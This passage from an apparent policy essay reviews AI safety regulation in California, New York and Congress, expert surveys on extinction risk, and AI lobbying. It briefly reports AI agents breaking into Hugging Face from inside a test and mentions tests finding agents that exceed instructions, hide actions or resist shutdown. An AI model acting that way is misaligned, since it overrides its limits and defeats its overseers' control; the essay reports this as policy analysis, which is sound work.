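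Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In a letter to the legislature, he wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

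Newsom was right that a model's price is a crude guide to the harm it can do. A cheap model that controls a chemical plant may deserve more attention than an expensive one that writes poems. But his argument is a weaker reason to do nothing about large models, because new and poorly understood capabilities tend to appear in them first, and a legislature can pass a second law about small ones.

His next decision suggests that size was not the main obstacle. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who warn of dangers. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.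 SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits, so the law that California adopted in response to warnings of catastrophe mainly requires companies to disclose what they are doing.

New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to have safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

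### Washington's campaign against state laws

While states were writing these laws, some members of Congress tried to stop them through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The main attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws inside a large budget bill. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The vote rejected the ban on state laws but did not create any federal rules.

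Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge those laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued since the order's first week that the president has no authority to ban state regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that a year of federal attempts had produced an order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute.

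Colorado weakened its AI law without a court ruling or an act of Congress. The state had passed a broad AI Act in 2024, aimed mostly at discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any judge had ruled, the legislature replaced the Act, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a version that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not fully explain the change, since legislators had already postponed the original Act once.

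Legislators in other states then introduced bills on frontier models, including SB 315 in Illinois and HB 286 in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored the Utah bill, which resembled California's law in requiring public safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. A state House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate. Fiefia later unseated a state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

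On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework for legislation that would replace state rules with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that a company serving all fifty states should not have to follow fifty definitions of the same product. But removing state rules before Congress passes a standard would leave frontier developers with very few binding duties in the United States.

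### From a ban to a slower pace

The next large public call, in October 2025, went much further than the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, signed it alongside politicians, clergy and celebrities.

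Eleven months later, in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in both houses of Congress that closely resembles that petition. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until there is a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks. Congress thus had a proposal for the pause requested in the 2023 letter, three and a half years after the letter. It is hard to credit either petition for the bill, because AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which may have prompted it instead.

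If anyone tries to pass the bill, its definition of superintelligence will affect which systems are banned. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The July agents had already met the second criterion. The ban could cover models that companies are using now if meeting a few such criteria were enough, but it might cover nothing for years if a system had to meet all of them.

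The calls of 2026 came from inside AI companies and concerned the pace of AI development. Employees published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July. On 12 September, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own, but the other two need competitors and foreign governments to agree.

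Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, saying the United States has to keep its lead over China because "Whoever wins AI wins." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the agreement he signed with technology companies that month as an attempt to strengthen safeguards without slowing development.

### Two voluntary arrangements

The Trump administration's first arrangement of 2026 was an executive order on the security of advanced AI, signed on 2 June. It told federal agencies to develop a framework under which companies can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three years earlier, but the order explicitly rules out treating the framework as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

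The second was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, a one-page document with four commitments:

- A company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problem it finds.
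- An independent outside auditor or evaluator carries out its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Trump signed the "super intelligence" accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* points out that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding and sets no penalty for companies that break it.

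The third commitment resembles Amodei's first proposal, published 17 days before the accord, which he also signed. The accord is looser, though, because it names no common auditor or testing method. Until the signatories agree on standards, each company can decide what counts as a satisfactory audit. The accord also contains nothing about pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

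That is a fair description of the politics of the day, but it leaves out the accord's concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A legislator who wants compulsory audits can now point out that the president and six companies have already agreed to audits in principle.

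### The bills before Congress

Committees of the House of Representatives approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Three of the bills deal most directly with frontier models. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate that Democrats will control after the November elections.

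Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the broadest bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and their duties vary with company size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists these duties as published descriptions of each model, risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict work on a model, including its use inside the company, after finding that the work "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

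The bill's sponsors have disagreed over preemption. The bill grew out of a draft that would have blocked state rules for three years. When the draft appeared in June, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what California's SB 53 covers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version, in which the federal rules would be a minimum and stricter state laws would remain in force. It would also make companies disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame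 and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not yet released the full text.

Lieu wrote the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran and introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, and they would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It would cover a company that offers its system to others only if the company also earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year.

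Lieu and Moran introduced the AI kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside "structured testing", and that the bill covers only systems a company offers to third parties. The agents in the July break-in began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before January.

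The American AI Security Act is the closest of the three to what Altman requested in 2023. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to it and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead without doing so if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk reports that the bill went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence.

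In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would legally require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays this from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The draft would also override state AI laws, and the negotiators had not published the text.

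None of this had produced a comprehensive federal law by 2 December 2026. On 1 December, Fiefia, Butler and Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, disagreed about preemption on a panel in Washington. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year, and that Schruers questioned how comprehensive any new law would be.

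### How much of the pause letter's list governments adopted

The call for a six-month pause was ignored more than any other. Companies kept training, governments declined to intervene, and Congress had no serious bill on the idea until September 2026. The rest of the letter was not simply ignored. The signatories also listed seven things they wanted from policymakers "at a minimum", and these have had very different outcomes.

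"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023, called for new regulators dedicated to AI. The EU has had an AI Office since 2024, but the United States has no federal equivalent. The letter also called for governments to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. Biden's executive order did some of this until Trump revoked it, and EU law still requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model crosses the threshold for systemic risk. Another of the letter's proposals was a way to tell real content from synthetic content, and the EU's AI Act includes a duty to mark AI-generated material so that software can detect it.

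Public funding for safety research was probably the easiest request to grant, and governments provided some through the safety institutes. Auditing has so far only been promised at the federal level in the United States, where the accord calls for it and the FRONTIER Act would require it.

In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on legal liability for harm caused by AI. Crowell & Moring list two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. The letter's last item was institutions that could cope with the economic and political disruption AI would cause. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a fund to retrain workers, paid for from revenue connected with data centers. He and Senator Mike Rounds also want a commission to study how to help workers as the job market changes.

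## Did disagreement among experts weaken the warnings?

One common explanation for the slow response to AI safety warnings is that the experts could not agree among themselves. The argument has three steps:

1. Lawmakers act on a new danger only when experts agree that it is serious.
2. AI experts disagreed about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.
3. Lawmakers therefore waited.

Experts disagreed in public. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025, considers it effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, uses these two estimates to show how far apart experts can be. Finding out what researchers between those extremes think requires surveying many of them.

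### What AI researchers think the odds are

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting those who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In 2016 it asked them to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run outcomes of machines that outperform people at every task. The median researcher gave 5 percent to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). In 2023 the median answer to that question was still 5 percent.

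In later rounds AI Impacts also asked directly about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Because the question covered both, a high answer does not necessarily mean that a researcher expects everyone to die. Each respondent saw one of up to three versions of the question. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 figures, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

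| Round | Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI advances cause it | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | Middle half of answers spans 19 points |
| 2022 | Humans' inability to control AI causes it | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | Middle half spans 29 points |
| 2023 | AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | Middle half spans 19 points |
| 2023 | Humans' inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | Middle half spans 29 points |
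| 2023 | AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | Middle half spans 19.9 points |
| 2024 | All three versions combined | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 26% of researchers gave at least 25% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. On the plain "AI advances" version of the question, the median doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small group changes its answers.

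Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its surveys did not respond. The 2022 round had 738 participants from two conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts widened the survey to six venues and got 2,778 responses, 15 percent of those it contacted. In December 2024 it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but worried people in every group may still have been keener to take part. Portfolio adds that the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws from.

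The answers also depend on how the question is worded, which is a reason for caution about the exact numbers. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities than those asked the broader question, in both 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. The graduates gave much lower numbers when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

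### What they agree on

In these surveys, researchers disagreed much more about the size of the risk than about whether it deserves attention. In the 2024 round, 51 percent gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, and 72 percent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up from 48 percent in 2016. A legislator who heard LeCun and Yampolskiy at the same hearing might conclude that the field had no common view, even though most researchers supported giving safety research more priority, the mildest request made by those warning about AI.

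Experts did disagree about how fast AI should progress, which was the subject of the pause letter. When researchers were asked in 2024 what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 percent chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one.

In 2023, 55 percent of researchers surveyed also thought that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. But Field found in his survey that many AI experts knew little about the core ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which draws on his results, describes two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't. Knowing little about AI safety may make experts less worried, but people who already fear a danger are also more likely to read about it.

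All four AI Impacts survey rounds predate the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and there is very little evidence of what researchers have thought since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in an online survey by Cybernews in October 2026, nearly 40 percent of 103 researchers wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. That is close to the 2024 figure, but the sample is too small and informal to show whether the incident changed researchers' views.

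### The sceptics' case

LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He argues that language models plan badly and have a poor grasp of the physical world, that intelligence does not include a wish to dominate, and that engineers will give more capable machines safe objectives. *The Economics of p(doom)* calls this position "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". The July agents fit LeCun's view in that they had no obvious wish to dominate anybody, but they planned well enough to break into another company, which their engineers had not intended.

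A commentary for policymakers from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank, described AI as one more step in a decades-long spread of mathematics and data into ordinary life. It noted that people still did the central work behind supposed AI discoveries by recasting old problems into a form the software could handle. That was a fair description in 2023, but by September 2026 people were using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades and to help design new viruses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

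The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models are unreliable and that making them larger will not produce general intelligence. He is therefore often counted among the sceptics, but he considers the unreliability of AI itself a reason for rules, and he signed the pause letter. He also testified beside Altman at the Senate hearing of May 2023, where he asked for a safety review before companies release systems widely, like the one for new medicines.

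Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the odds of an asteroid strike from physics. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, and no theory for calculating its probability, so estimates rest on personal judgement. They added that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable citizens can reject.

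The wording effects in the AI Impacts surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the probability estimates. Their conclusion about policy is harder to accept in full, because governments routinely prepare for wars, new diseases and other events whose probability nobody can calculate. Their argument is strongest against restrictions that depend on a particular probability, such as a ban that makes sense at 20 percent but not at 0.1 percent.

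The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, replied that "scientific claims require falsifiability". Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubted the scenario in which an AI releases an engineered plague. He compared making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one piece out of order ruins it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thought a clever enough system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work,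 but that person would still face the same difficulties with temperature and sequence.

Khlaaf is right that nobody can test a forecast of extinction in advance, but researchers can test parts of the argument behind it. They can check whether AI agents exceed their instructions, hide what they do or resist shutdown, and some tests have already found such behavior.

### Can a small probability justify a rule?

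On BBC Newsnight in September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton agreed with the sceptics that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. But he said 10 percent within a decade did not seem unreasonable to him and that people "should obviously be cautious" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

This reply compares the cost of a rule with the harm it can be expected to prevent. A rule is worth having if Δp × H > C, where Δp is how much it lowers the probability of the disaster, H is the harm the disaster would do, and C is the cost of the rule. Suppose AI had a 1 percent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive, and a reporting law removed one hundredth of that risk. The law would save 830,000 lives on average. If the danger were a tenth as large, it would still save 83,000, a large benefit compared with the paperwork required.

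This argument is persuasive for cheap measures, but the same multiplication would support a rule against any imaginable catastrophe with a high enough death toll. Legislators also need to know Δp, the effect of the rule, which is even harder to estimate than the danger. A badly designed pause could have no effect, or increase the risk by holding back only the most careful companies. It would also delay any good that AI might do, so *The Economics of p(doom)* asks what chance of doom a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster growth.

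Governments already tend to act on modest odds of less extreme disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, see how others reasoned and then revise their ratings. They judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, a much lower threshold than in the extinction surveys. Many risk-management frameworks treat such odds as intolerable and would normally require action to reduce them.

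### Do catastrophe warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics of the catastrophe warnings wanted more regulation, but of a different kind. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published a paper calling language models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability without understanding them. They also warned about biased training data and environmental costs. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, the four replied that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, fake media and the concentration of power. They called for rules requiring companies to be transparent.

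Researchers' priorities partly support these critics. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 percent thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. The 272 Delphi experts did not clearly favour any one danger. Only 26.8 percent put weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, among their top three.

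*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge that talk of existential risk is a distraction into causal steps. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment, and so draws attention from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made more people worry about catastrophe. It takes more seriously the possibility that technology executives could use the subject to push for self-regulation.

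Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's current harms, in survey experiments published in PNAS in 2025. In such experiments, randomly chosen groups see different messages and then answer the same questions, so the message is the likely cause of any difference in their answers. People who encountered narratives about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Worrying more about one danger from AI therefore does not seem to make a person worry less about another.

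A legislature is different because it has limited hearing time and staff, and a newspaper has only one front page. Hoes and Gilardi's results do not show how legislators or editors divide their attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar point about funding and regulators. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that governments have been distracted, with political energy in the United States, Britain and Europe gathering around "future, speculative systems".

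Legislation only partly fits that claim. The EU kept its requirements to assess systemic risks while postponing its rules on hiring and credit software. Colorado weakened its law against algorithmic discrimination in the same year that California's law on catastrophic risk took effect. But the EU's AI Act began as a law on everyday uses of AI, and in 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers fake intimate images, and passed nothing on loss of control. Companies also had their own reasons to fight the discrimination rules, which would have applied to far more of them than a law on frontier models does.

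The two kinds of harm may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI does to politics and society now could worsen other existential risks. A country that can't agree on basic facts, for example, would probably handle a pandemic badly. If that is right, a law against political deepfakes would help a little with both camps' concerns.

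### Doubt as a political tool

In his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed that people could use doubt about superintelligence for political ends, whether or not the doubt was justified. He drew on the precedent of the tobacco industry, which spent decades promoting doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to delay regulation. He thought most of the scepticism about superintelligence at the time was honest.

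Coxon has since offered some evidence for Baum's worry. He claims that AI executives choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If so, companies have been understating a danger they believe in. But this is one former employee's account, whereas the tobacco case rests on internal company documents that showed what executives knew. Nothing comparable is public about AI companies and superintelligence.

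Other evidence counts against Baum's scenario. Tobacco companies denied the danger, whereas the heads of leading AI companies signed the Statement on AI Risk. Several of the sharpest doubters, such as Gebru and Khlaaf, want stricter rules for companies, so they make poor allies for an industry trying to avoid regulation. Trump could reject a slowdown by pointing to China, without disputing the science. Noema reverses Baum's charge, contending that stories about superintelligence are being used deliberately for political ends. Each side can accuse the other of exploiting uncertainty, and neither accusation helps establish how dangerous AI is.

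### Did lawmakers wait for experts to agree?

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of expert dissent influencing a bill. In August 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly opposed it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House of Representatives, cited Li when announcing her own opposition. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, so politicians could cite a famous scientist for either position. Li mainly objected that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and developers who share their models openly. That is a criticism of the remedy, and it does not depend on any view about extinction.

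On the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that Li and other scholars would advise the state on AI. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and SB 53 includes all three. The experts had not agreed on how likely a catastrophe was, but they had found measures that made sense to people with very different estimates.

The EU and New York also passed laws while experts still disagreed, so lawmakers sometimes act without a consensus. Nor is a consensus always enough to make them act. Climate scientists have overwhelmingly agreed for decades that people are warming the planet, but Congress has never passed a national carbon price.

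In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters who expected governments to be slow to restrict advanced AI also gave other reasons. They argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its development.

Expert disagreement probably helps explain why no government imposed a pause, since researchers were split almost evenly on whether to slow down. It is a weak explanation for why there is no federal law on safety plans and incident reports, because a legislator could support such a law while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act while experts still disagreed.

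## Did lobbying, rivalry with China and the workings of Congress hold regulation back?

Congress might have passed nothing even if every expert had agreed. Companies that a law on frontier models would cover had reasons to fight it, and politicians who wanted to stay ahead of China had a reason not to regulate them. The American system also gives opponents many chances to stop a bill. These explanations overlap, since a lobbyist can cite China when arguing against a bill that has already stalled, but the evidence for each is different.

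### Lobbyists and what they spent

Lobbying can slow a bill without changing anyone's mind about the danger. A company's lobbyists meet legislators and their staff, explain what the bill would cost and suggest softer wording or further study. Few congressional offices employ anyone who can check a technical claim about a frontier model, so offices often depend on the people who built it.

Lobbyists in Washington must disclose their clients, subjects and spending every quarter. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, uses these disclosures to count the lobbyists working on AI, data centers and autonomous vehicles. Their number was flat from 2020 until it began to climb in 2023.

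| Year | Lobbyists who reported work on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

Corporations and their trade groups did 82 percent of the hiring of AI lobbyists in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91. Groups that work on AI governance and civil rights also lobbied, but they typically spent no more than the low six figures, according to an OpenSecrets analysis that Truthout republished as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Microsoft spent $10.1 million that year on federal lobbying across all issues.

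The companies that only make AI spent little on lobbying at first. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Anthropic also registered to lobby in 2023. It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Between July and September 2026, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI all set quarterly records for lobbying spending. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), published by the government watchdog POGO, puts their combined spending for the quarter at about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million and attributes the difference to accounting methods.

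Even the higher figure is modest by the technology industry's standards. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and $24.2 million in all of 2024. Much of Meta's lobbying is about other matters, such as children's safety and privacy.

In 2024, some lawmakers and lobbyists called the AI industry's lobbying campaign a success and pointed to the lack of movement on any AI bill, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) contrasts many companies' cooperative public stance with how they behaved in closed-door meetings. Tanglis and O'Grady go further and conclude that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI".

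The rise in AI lobbying after 2022 does not prove that lobbying held regulation back. Companies hire lobbyists when legislators start writing bills, so the numbers would have risen even if the lobbyists had achieved nothing. Some of the growth also came from relabelling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had lobbied on technology policy had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist (*AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*).

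Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that when a company lists a bill in its lobbying disclosures, this doesn't reveal whether the company supported it. Anthropic, which has backed several safety laws, was also fighting the Pentagon in early 2026 over how the military could use its models, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) found the subjects of that dispute in the company's lobbying filing. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), said AI companies' lobbying was as much about winning an industrial policy that supports AI as about deterring regulation.

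Research on other subjects also suggests caution about blaming lobbying. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington and found little direct link between a side's money and its success. Policy stayed the same on more than half of the issues. That outcome helps those who want no new law, which on AI has often meant the industry.

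The industry was much less successful when it needed Congress to act. Overriding state AI rules was a dominant subject of lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium that would have blocked them.

### Who fought California's bill

The fight over SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, left a clearer record of lobbying than anything in Congress, because companies had to take a position on a finished text. Meta wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google said it would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. More than 130 startup founders and the investor Y Combinator warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard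 to kill this AI regulation* (2024). OpenAI said businesses might leave the state (Fortune, 2024). Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) also lists as opponents the US Chamber of Commerce, several technology trade groups and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed.

The supporters included the Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk and the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times, according to the newspaper's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Anthropic came to view the bill more favourably after Wiener amended it in response to the industry, and wrote to Newsom that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", as Pluribus News reported. Some critics had called the bill a plot by large AI companies to shut out smaller competitors. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, written from the supporters' side,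 notes that OpenAI, Meta and Google then opposed it.

Newsom vetoed the bill after this campaign and signed a weaker law a year later, which is consistent with successful lobbying. But the legislature had passed the bill despite hearing the same objections from the same companies. Newsom also gave reasons of his own, and his veto message did not deny that the bill was a serious attempt at mandatory governance, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted. The companies probably affected what California's law requires more than whether the state has one.

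### The campaign money of 2026

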